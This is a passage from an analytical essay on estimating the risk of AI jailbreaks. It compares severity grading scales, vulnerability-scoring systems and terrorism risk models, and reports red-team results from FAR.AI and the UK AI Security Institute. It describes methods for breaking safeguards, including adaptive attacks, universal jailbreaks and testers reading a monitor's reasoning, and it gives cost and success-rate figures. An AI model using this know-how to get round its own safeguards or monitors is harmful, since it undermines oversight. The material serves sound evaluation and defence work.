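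CNAS had proposed its own scale in June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Its four criteria are how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people could obtain or reproduce the method, and depth. Depth, which neither industry scale scores separately, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a Fable 5 jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to long tasks.

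### Grading one jailbreak

An invented case shows how the Forum's scores work. A researcher reports a jailbreak that gets a model to find serious flaws in web server software, most of which existing tools miss. The model still refuses to write malware. The user has to know a lot about security and correct the model several times. Finding the method took two months and $40,000 of computation.

A reviewer might give this jailbreak 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. The table follows it through three later events.

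| | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Severity | Likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Someone posts the method online | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Someone else publishes a tool that automates it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A free model can find the same flaws | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The sum more than doubles although the model and its safeguards have not changed. A developer that graded only the private report would soon have an outdated grade. The last row also shows why capability gain needs its special role. Simple addition would still rate the jailbreak as serious as when the method first appeared online, although attackers no longer have any reason to use it.

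Reviewers could disagree about the scores. One could give "most of which existing tools miss" a 1 or a 3 for capability gain, depending on which tools they tried and how much the remaining flaws matter. If another reviewer differed by one point on every score, the first sum could be anything from 1 to 8. Errors would rarely all go in the same direction, but the Forum has good reason to test its framework on many jailbreaks before anyone relies on it.

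### What grades are good for

The strongest argument for grading is that it needs no model of the attackers. Clymer and colleagues' estimate of uplift depends on how many people attempt an attack and how long they are willing to spend on it, and nobody knows either with much confidence. Grading a jailbreak requires facts that reviewers can mostly establish in a laboratory, by running the technique on a range of tasks, giving the same tasks to other models, and watching how much help a novice needs.

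Grading also turns a general disagreement about severity into specific questions. If the Forum's scale had existed in June, the government and Anthropic would each have had to score the Fable 5 jailbreak on capability gain and scope. If they disagreed about capability gain, they could have tested whether other models found the same flaws, and if they disagreed about scope, they could have tried the technique on other kinds of attack. Neither test requires an estimate of how many hackers were ready to use the jailbreak.

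A team with a long list of jailbreaks may need only an order of priority. If 30 reports are open and engineers can fix three a week, the team has to choose which three to fix first. It can also set deadlines in advance, such as a day for critical jailbreaks and a month for low-severity ones, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency.

CNAS also wants the US government to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. The mildest response is to patch the particular jailbreak. Stronger ones are to correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with verified identities, and end public access. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers would probably target. In June, the government went almost directly to the strongest response while the severity was still in dispute.

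CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry, so that the grading is not left to developers. This would reduce the conflict of interest in letting a developer pick the baseline for its own product. Government testers may also come to know more about that baseline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026.

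### Why a sum of scores is not a risk

Software security teams have graded flaws in this way for decades. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes CVSS, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Raters choose a category for each of several characteristics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much data it could expose. In version 3, a formula used these categories to calculate scores for impact and exploitability, then added the two.

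Critics object that the categories are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. "High" is worse than "low", but nobody has established how much worse. Adding the numbers assigned to these categories treats the same rank on different scales as the same amount, which it may not be. Version 4 replaced the formula with groups of flaws ranked by experts, which removes the arithmetic but still yields only a ranking.

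The same objection applies to the jailbreak scales. Suppose that each extra point of capability gain multiplies the expected harm by ten, while each extra point of ease of discovery only doubles it. Take two jailbreaks that differ only on these scores, the first with a capability gain of 3 and an ease of discovery of 0, and the second with 1 and 2. Their sums are equal, but the first has 25 times the expected harm, because scoring two points higher on gain multiplies harm by 100 and scoring two points lower on ease of discovery divides it by four. If the second jailbreak's ease of discovery rose to 3, it would have the higher sum, but the first would still have 12.5 times its expected harm.

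The Forum's ceiling should prevent some of these reversals by keeping a jailbreak with little capability gain from reaching a high rating. A scale without such a limit is more exposed to them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, calculates a score out of 10 as

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

Here BV is the share of companies whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of models, RT is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and FD is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%. A jailbreak that affects every company and model with a fidelity of 98%, but cannot be adapted to another subject, scores 6.94. A developer would probably want to treat these two jailbreaks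 very differently, depending on which subject the second one works on. The formula also has no term for how much an attacker gains.

Adding the scores would rank jailbreaks correctly if each point on every score multiplied risk by the same factor. The scores would then be logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. Anthropic has something like this in mind when it calls its levels logarithmic "in spirit". To show that the levels are actually logarithmic, someone would have to establish that moving from an expert user to a novice increases risk by as much as moving from a secret technique to a public one. Even then, the scale would give only relative risks. A developer would know that one jailbreak was, for example, 16 times as dangerous as another, but not whether either was likely to cause harm.

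The Forum's "likelihood" score could mislead readers because it covers only how easily someone could find and use a jailbreak. The chance that anyone will use the jailbreak also depends on how many people want to, which grading leaves out. A public, fully automated jailbreak gets the maximum score of 6 whether ten people or ten thousand want to use it.

Some security specialists responded to the criticism of CVSS by abandoning scores. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the US cybersecurity agency CISA developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which a team answers a few questions about a flaw, including whether anyone is already exploiting it and whether attackers could automate the attack. The answers lead directly to an action, such as monitoring the flaw or fixing it immediately. A similar decision tree for jailbreaks would keep most of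 the practical benefit of grades without producing a result that could be mistaken for a measurement.

### How software security got its probabilities

Others responded by estimating the probability directly. FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers somewhere will try to exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days.

Unlike grades such as "medium", these estimates can be added up to give the expected number of exploited flaws. If a company's systems contain 200 flaws with an EPSS estimate of 2% each, it can expect attackers to exploit about four of them somewhere in the world within the month. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 98%.

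EPSS depends on three kinds of data. The first is a public catalogue of well over a hundred thousand known flaws, each with its own identifier, so that people can tell when two reports concern the same flaw. The second is a description of each flaw, including its age, the product it affects, its CVSS categories and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The third is a record of attempts to exploit particular flaws, which security companies and researchers collect using sensors across the internet, such as intrusion detectors and decoy computers.

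Together, these records show which flaws attackers later exploited and what those flaws had in common. A statistical model learns these patterns and uses them to estimate, each day, the probability that attackers will try to exploit each flaw in the catalogue within the next month. Anyone with the sensor data can then check whether attackers did try to exploit about 2% of the flaws given an estimate of 2%.

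Jailbreaks lack most of this. They have no common catalogue, and it is often unclear whether two prompts are the same jailbreak or two different ones. Attempts to use them pass through the developer's own systems, where outside sensors can't observe them. There are also far fewer cases to learn from. If a developer knew of 30 serious jailbreaks and had seen attackers use three of them, it would estimate that attackers use 10% of such jailbreaks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

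Developers could close part of the gap by recording attempts to use jailbreaks they have learned to block, just as the sensors behind EPSS record attempts whether or not they succeed. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, should be able to count how often people try the technique that Amazon reported. If companies pooled these counts and graded each jailbreak, they could eventually learn how often attackers try jailbreaks of a given grade. EPSS already uses CVSS categories as inputs to its predictions. However, the counts would miss attackers who changed a technique enough to evade the classifier, who are probably the most skilled.

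### Jailbreaks that nobody has reported

Neither grades nor a system like EPSS would cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported. EPSS gives no estimate for a flaw until it is in the catalogue, and reviewers cannot score a technique they have not seen. The deployment failure probability depends on both known and unknown jailbreaks, and mostly on the unknown ones once a developer has repaired the known ones.

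A model may be open to many jailbreaks at once. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. If the developer of such a model fixed one jailbreak after receiving a report of it, the grade would accurately describe that jailbreak, but perhaps a hundred others would remain open.

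A list of grades can therefore make the better model look worse. Suppose one company pays people to attack its model for a year, and they find five medium-grade jailbreaks, all of which it repairs. Another company lets a few people try for a week, and they find one. The second list is shorter mainly because the search was so limited, and a customer who compared the lists would be rewarding the company that searched less.

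Ease of discovery comes closest to covering what is still unknown, since it indicates how soon someone else might find the same jailbreak. It can also warn of other jailbreaks, because if a researcher found a serious one in an afternoon using public methods, other people using similar methods will probably find more. But the scales have no place to record this inference about the safeguard as a whole, so they would give a jailbreak the same grade whether it was the only weakness in a strong defence or one of hundreds in a weak one.

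A developer could also count how often it receives jailbreaks of each grade and use the counts as discovery rates in the exposure formula. This works better for minor jailbreaks than for serious ones. If the developer received one critical jailbreak in the past year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about one every 40 years to five or six a year. Collecting data for longer would narrow the interval, but capability gain depends on the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak that was critical in 2026 might score zero in 2028. The developer would have to regrade the old jailbreaks before combining the two years.

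## The view that probabilities mislead when the opponent can choose

Suppose there are two ways past a safeguard. Route A works 1% of the time and route B works 40% of the time. A red team that spends 95% of its tries on A and the rest on B can expect to report a success rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

or about 3%. An attacker who finds B will succeed 40% of the time. The 3% depends on how the red team divided its effort, and attackers have no reason to divide theirs in the same way.

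Terrorism analysts had a long argument about this problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US national laboratories proposed estimating terrorism risk with probabilistic risk assessment, a method that began with studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Critics objected that a terrorist's choice of attack depends on what the defender does and what the terrorist knows, so it has no fixed frequency as the failure of a pump or valve does.

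### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect relied on one formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does. A target with a 10% chance of attack, a 50% chance that the attack succeeds and 100 deaths if it does has a risk of five expected deaths. Clymer and colleagues estimate harm from an AI model in much the same way, by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

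Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. One reason is that the formula leaves out correlations between its factors, and attackers create correlations by choosing when to attack. Suppose a route works 80% of the time on half of all days and never on the others, and an attacker uses it on every good day and no others. The average threat is 50% and the average vulnerability is 40%, so the formula gives a 20% chance of a successful attack on any given day. The real chance is 40%.

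Even the meaning of "vulnerability" depends on the attacker. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If that chance takes a random value between 0% and 100% each day, an attacker who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after ten days on average. Against the same defences, an attacker who acts at 50% or more will succeed 75% of the time, after two days on average.

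Past success rates can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox invented the following record of two types of attack, X and Y.

| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y is the easier attack for both groups. X looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against X, and if this pushes everyone towards Y, each group's success rate will roughly double. A red team could produce the same misleading result if its best members all worked on one technique.

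### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can strike one of two targets, say two port cities called East and West. Both sides initially believe that an attack on East has a 30% chance of success and an attack on West 60%. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can either protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

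An attacker who learns nothing more will choose West, as a conventional analysis predicts, so the defender should protect West. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on West would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker will turn to East, which the defender has left open. Brown and Cox calculate that protecting West in this situation saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves an expected 576,000.

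Their assumptions also give the expected deaths in the other cases. In the last row the attacker prefers East if both attacks would work.

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Protect East | Protect West | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on West would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether an attack on either port would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

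The probability of an attack on East is zero in the first row, 40% in the second and 30% in the third. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn has no single correct value to put into the formula, even with perfect estimates of each attack's chance of success.

Brown and Cox say that the risk is lowest in the third case, because it is the only one in which the attacker might learn that neither attack would work and decide not to attack. This seems wrong, because the better-informed attacker does more damage. The chance of an attack falls to 72% in the third case, but every attack succeeds. When the attacker can learn nothing, an attack is certain but succeeds only 60% of the time.

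People who misuse an AI model are usually closer to the third case than terrorists are. A terrorist group may get only one chance to test a plan, but someone with a jailbreak can often learn whether it works by trying it, at the risk of losing an account. In the two-route example, an attacker who knows of both routes but not which is better could try each one five times. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 93%. Someone who took the red team's 3% as the chance per try would predict 26% for ten tries.

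Publishing an estimate can change the behaviour it describes. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacks the experts called most likely would then never happen. An attacker who doesn't know which attacks are feasible might instead choose the one the experts think most likely to succeed. Even a random ranking would then appear accurate. A company that publishes success rates for each type of jailbreak could have either effect on its own figures.

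### The review of the bioterrorism model

The dispute had practical consequences because the Department of Homeland Security had built a large model of this kind. Its Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006 estimated the risk from the deliberate release of each of 28 biological agents, to help officials find gaps in the country's defences and decide where to invest. The model was an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into a series of steps and gives a probability to each possible outcome of a step. Some steps depended on chance, such as how a disease spreads, and others were decisions by the terrorists. The department asked experts for probabilities for those decisions too.

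A US National Research Council committee reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, but it also objected to how the model represented terrorists. It wrote that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

The difference matters most when the defender changes something. In the 2006 model, the probability of each terrorist decision did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. If the government bought 100 million doses of anthrax vaccine, the estimated deaths from an anthrax attack would fall, but the estimated chance that terrorists choose anthrax would stay the same until somebody asked the experts again. A terrorist who read about the purchase might well choose another disease. The National Research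 Council recommended against basing decisions on the model until the department corrected it.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* says that probability theory is adequate for expressing uncertainty in this field and that no alternative is needed. The committee also wanted the department to keep using event trees, alongside models in which terrorists pursue their own aims. The report's chapter on remedies recommends red teaming as a cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents, but cautions that it only reveals vulnerabilities and does not directly help in choosing between different kinds of defence. In the two-route example, the red team did its job by finding route B, and the problem came from averaging B with A.

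### The defence of probabilistic methods

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues replied to the committee in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack, an earthquake or a machine failure, is conditional on what the analyst currently knows.

A defender can reasonably assign a probability to an attacker's decision, even if the attacker made it long ago and for good reasons. The decision can be uncertain to the defender in the same sense that a coin toss is uncertain to someone who hasn't seen the result. The coin has already landed, but that person can still reasonably give heads a probability of one half. The defender also has to divide a budget, and will end up protecting some targets more than others even without estimating which attack is likelier.

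Ezell and colleagues also answered the complaint that their probabilities ignored the enemy's thinking. Intelligence agencies watch terrorist groups continuously and are among the best sources on what those groups want and can do. An expert who gives a group a 5% chance of choosing anthrax has presumably considered what the group knows about vaccines. On this view, the probability already reflects the attacker's reasoning, and analysts can combine such judgements with other models of terrorist behaviour.

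Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for information that only the terrorists have. They also doubted that experts make such predictions well, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on forecasts of political events. Ezell pointed to a US military forecasting project with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found simple models could come close to those targets largely by assuming that current conditions would continue. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict. A forecast of AI misuse based on past attacks has the same weakness.

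Ezell also complained that toy examples do not prove that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but their examples show only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does so in practice, and it could still be "useful" despite a few counterexamples. Their objection to the expert's 5% is more damaging. Even if 5% fairly summarises what the expert knows, it describes the present defences, and a defender deciding whether to buy vaccine needs to know what the probability would be after buying it.

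### Putting a probability on the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis is meant to supply that second number. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced the method, which keeps probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision. Banks knew the bioterrorism dispute firsthand because he sat on the review committee, as he mentions in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*.

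Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, set out the steps. When the attacker can observe the defences first, the defender should choose the defence d that gives the highest value of

Σ ψ(d, a) × p(a | d)

Here ψ(d, a) is how well the defender expects to do if the attacker takes action a, and p(a | d) is the probability that the attacker takes that action after seeing d. The sum covers every action open to the attacker. The hard part is estimating p(a | d). To do this, the defender writes down the attacker's problem as the attacker would see it, puts a probability distribution on every part of it the defender doesn't know, and simulates many possible attackers. The estimate of p(a | d) is the share of them for whom a is the best choice.

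For the two routes, the developer begins with the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Suppose every attacker wants the blocked help, has one try, and can use route A at no cost. Route B takes preparation. If success is worth 1 to the attacker and preparing B costs c, an attacker who knows both success rates will choose B when

0.40 − c > 0.01

that is, when c is below 0.39.

The developer knows neither c nor who has heard of B. Suppose it judges that c could be anything from 0 to 0.5 with equal probability, and that half of attackers know about B. In a simulation of 10,000 attackers, about 5,000 will know about B, and for 78% of those the preparation will be worth the cost. About 3,900 therefore choose B, so the estimate of p(B) is 39%. The chance that an attacker succeeds is

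0.39 × 40% + 0.61 × 1% = 16.2%

Finally, suppose the developer must choose between closing route A completely and making route B harder, which would cut B's success rate from 40% to 30%. Attackers see the change and choose a route again.

| | Attackers choosing B | Success rate with the red team's mix of tries | Success rate from the attacker model | Success rate on the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
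| No change | 39% | 2.95% | 16.2% | 40% |
| Close A | 40% | 2.00% | 16.0% | 40% |
| Cut B to 30% | 29% | 2.45% | 9.4% | 30% |

A developer who relied on the red team's average would close A and achieve almost nothing. Under the attacker model, it is better to work on B, partly because some attackers would then decide B isn't worth the trouble.

The 16.2% depends on an invented figure for how many attackers know about B. The estimate is 4% if 10% of attackers know about it and 28% if 90% do. The choice of defence depends much less on this figure. With the other assumptions unchanged, cutting B to 30% is better than closing A as long as at least about 7% of attackers know about B. A model with poor inputs can therefore still support a decision, but a developer would need far better evidence to publish the 16.2% as its failure rate.

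Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in such a model: whether a given attempt works; what the attacker wants, knows and has the resources to do; and how the attacker decides, since some people calculate and others copy whatever they saw last. The developer can mix these possibilities. For example, if a third of attackers choose between A and B in the red team's proportions and the rest calculate, the estimate becomes 11.8%.

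Records of earlier attacks can help when attackers tend to keep using the same routes. A simple rule gives each route a small starting count, adds the number of attackers seen using it, and divides by the total for all routes. If routes A and B each start at one, and 18 attackers have been seen using A and two using B, the probability that the next attacker uses B is 3/22, or about 14%. AI developers have much more such data than counterterrorism officials do. But the records leave out attackers the developer failed to notice, and they would be out of date once someone posted route B on a public forum.

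The method is most awkward when each side has to guess what the other is thinking. Suppose the developer can secretly monitor one route and stop 99% of the attempts on it. An attacker who thinks the developer chose at random will take B. An attacker who expects the developer to have foreseen this will take A, a developer who foresees that will monitor A instead, and so on without end. Banks and colleagues report that, outside highly structured games such as chess, people rarely go beyond two steps of this reasoning, and suggest that the analyst stop when no information supports another step. In this case the developer hardly needs to guess, because monitoring B limits the attacker to a success rate of at most 1%, whatever the attacker believes, while monitoring A leaves B open at 40%.

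### Preparing for the worst case

That last argument is an example of worst-case reasoning, which Brown and Cox recommend whenever the defender cannot tell what the attacker knows. Their version is robust optimization, in which the defender lists the probabilities consistent with the available facts, finds the largest expected loss each defence could produce, and picks the defence for which that loss is smallest. For the two ports, the largest expected losses are 612,000 deaths if the defender protects East, 342,000 for West and 144,000 for both, so the defender should protect both lightly.

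This gives the defender a limit on expected losses that holds in every case on the list, without any estimate of which case is most likely. But in some of those cases, another choice would do better. If the attacker can learn nothing, protecting both ports leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting West.

Cox had earlier recommended a related approach. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him on models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The National Research Council described a larger such model, with a third stage for limiting the damage after an attack. It acknowledged that the model was very conservative, because the defender must protect against the worst possible attacks, but said that good management does exactly this. Banks and colleagues object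 that planning for the most damaging attack leads to expensive protection, and that real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating than the model assumes.

A further difficulty with AI safeguards is that the worst possible attacker has unlimited time. If such an attacker can eventually break every safeguard, the worst-case probability of failure is 100% for all of them. In the two-route example, an attacker with unlimited independent tries will get through whether the success rate per try is 40%, 30%, or, if the developer has closed B, 1%. A developer who looked only at the worst-case probability would have no reason to prefer any of these three rates over the others.

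The options can be ranked again once the attacker's number of tries is limited. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 99.4% at a rate of 40%, 97.2% at 30% and 9.6% at 1%. Closing B is clearly the best of the three, and the small improvement to B that looked good against attackers with one try makes almost no difference. But ten tries is an assumption about the attacker, just as the share who know about B was. Worst-case reasoning avoids having to predict what attackers will choose, but it still requires assumptions about what they can do. The committee's worst-case model, for example, assumed limits on the terrorists' money and technology.

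The worst-case figure also covers only the routes on the list. If the red team missed a route C that works 90% of the time, the figure of 40% is too low. The simulation also fails here because simulated attackers can only choose routes the developer has thought of.

### Saying which attacker the probability is for

Both sides of the terrorism dispute accepted that some probabilities make sense. Brown and Cox's examples start with 30% and 60% chances that particular attacks succeed, and the committee wanted probabilities for everything outside the adversaries' control. Both objected to assigning a probability to an attacker's choice without modelling how the attacker makes it.

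For an attacker of a given kind who makes one try, the two parts are easy to separate:

P(success) = Σ P(attacker chooses the route) × P(success on that route)

where the sum covers every route. Red teams can measure the second factor. "An attacker who knows route B and has one try succeeds 40% of the time" is a meaningful claim that another team could check, provided the attackers have similar skill and the safeguard has not changed.

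Estimating the first factor requires a model, however simple, of how attackers choose. The red team's 3% already includes one, because it is the success rate of an attacker who picks A 95% of the time regardless of what works. That could be roughly right for casual users who copy prompts from the same website, but it is almost certainly wrong for someone who has spent a month studying the safeguard. A single figure for all attackers would also require the share of each kind, and there is little evidence on who misuses AI models.

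A developer that has tested both routes can report 1% and 40% and say what an attacker would have to know to use each. If it reports a single figure of 3% instead, it is making a claim about how attackers behave that a red team's results alone cannot support.

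## How much better attackers do when they adapt

A fixed attack is one that the tester prepares before seeing how the target responds. Fixed attacks take little effort to run, and testers can repeat them exactly on every new model. Adaptive attacks take more work because someone has to develop them afresh for each safeguard. If the results of fixed attacks predicted the results of adaptive ones, developers could skip most of the adaptive testing. For example, if adaptation always made attackers ten times as likely to succeed, a developer could estimate the adaptive success rate by multiplying the fixed rate by ten. But if adaptation raised the rate from 1% to 2% for one safeguard and from 1% to 95% for another, the developer could not tell from fixed attacks which safeguard was better.

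Many published scores come from fixed attacks. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests systems with publicly known jailbreaks and reports how far the share of acceptable answers falls. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing both offline tests and attacks by testers inside and outside the company. But the refusal rates it published for the two models come from its own set of jailbreak evaluations, and the difference could be larger or smaller for an attacker who had spent a week studying Astra.

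### Defences that failed once attackers studied them

Researchers met this problem years ago with image classifiers, programs that label what a picture contains. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and many papers proposed defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that other researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks (they cite Athalye and colleagues, 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues, 2020, among others). Designers who know which attacks a test will use can build a defence that stops those attacks but few others.

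Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, found the same weakness in defences for language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Using attacks tuned to each defence and a lot of computing power, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original scores were therefore almost useless for predicting how well these defences would withstand a determined attacker.

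Nasr and colleagues blame two habits. Some teams test a defence with old prompts that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose attack program on a small budget, without adjusting it to the defence. The researchers consider this testing worse than that done for image classifiers a decade ago.

Their 90% is not an estimate for a commercial product, because they tested each defence by itself, whereas the best-protected products combine several layers. In some of their settings, the attacker can also see the model's internal workings. They tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately ignored how hard it was to break. They think a defence that a cluster of processors can break within a day offers no real security. Someone who takes the effort view would object that a day on a cluster is very different from ten minutes on a laptop, and would want to know which of these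 the attack needed.

### Fifteen hundred fixed attacks on four models

FAR.AI ran a large test of commercial models in the summer of 2026, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500, choosing combinations that tend to work.

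FAR.AI's researchers tried every attack on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least three quarters of the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it passed all three rounds in at least one domain.

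| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These costs are less exact than they look, and FAR.AI's headline gap of more than a hundredfold mixes two kinds of estimate. The $58 and $278 are averages, the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a model of an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens each candidate on a few requests and then checks the survivors carefully. The two methods can give very different results. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24, while the modelled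 attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the screening step. If the modelled attacker is used throughout, the estimates for biology show no gap, because random search found no universal jailbreak there on Grok 4.5 either. In the other four domains, the two strongest models still cost at least about 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

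The judge's errors also affect these results. It missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If it made these errors evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, so the 75% threshold would in effect require success on about 98% of requests. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% and would usually miss the threshold. This may be one reason random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

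The errors were probably uneven, since some expert attacks passed the biology test on an older model, Grok 4.3. The errors also don't explain the gap between the models. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are earlier models from the companies that did best. After a second review, they counted none of the responses as a successful jailbreak.

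All 1,500 attacks were fixed. FAR.AI excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack to its responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI notes that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The red-teamer who wrote the 500 expert attacks drew on experience with other systems and did not tailor the attacks to any of the four models.

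FAR.AI therefore calls its result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Even for attacks of this kind, 1,500 failed attempts cannot rule out a success rate of one in a thousand. Five days after the launch, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, and a co-author wrote in AI Frontiers that the safeguards on frontier models are not robust and that researchers consistently find ways around them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under adaptive attack

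The UK's AI Security Institute had already attacked one of the two models that held up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing before the July launch, in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed exploits for them, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

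OpenAI says that it worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak the institute reported. It also points out that the testers had help that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block a response and the exact wording of the policy it applies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published the system card, so it faced safeguards that OpenAI had already repaired. The repairs may explain part of the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the institute found new universal jailbreaks after earlier repairs and expects further testing to find similar ones.

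Tests of GPT-5.5 show much the same contrast. According to The Decoder, the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. When FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5, it found no universal jailbreak. The institute had also broken Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours, though that was before Anthropic retrained its classifier.

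A cost "above $14,200" therefore applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. If one of the institute's experts needed ten hours to break GPT-5.6 Sol, at a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, the cost would be $3,000. That expert would have had OpenAI's help. An outsider might have to pay far more, but we can't tell from FAR.AI's figure how much more.

### What the institute's testers had that FAR.AI's attacks lacked

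The two tests differ in several ways. Domain is the easiest to dismiss as an explanation, because FAR.AI also tried cyber requests on GPT-5.6 Sol and found nothing. In general, though, domain does make a large difference. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system for the GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that developers can more easily block a type of request that has few harmless uses. Biology results are therefore weak evidence of how long a model's cyber safeguards would last.

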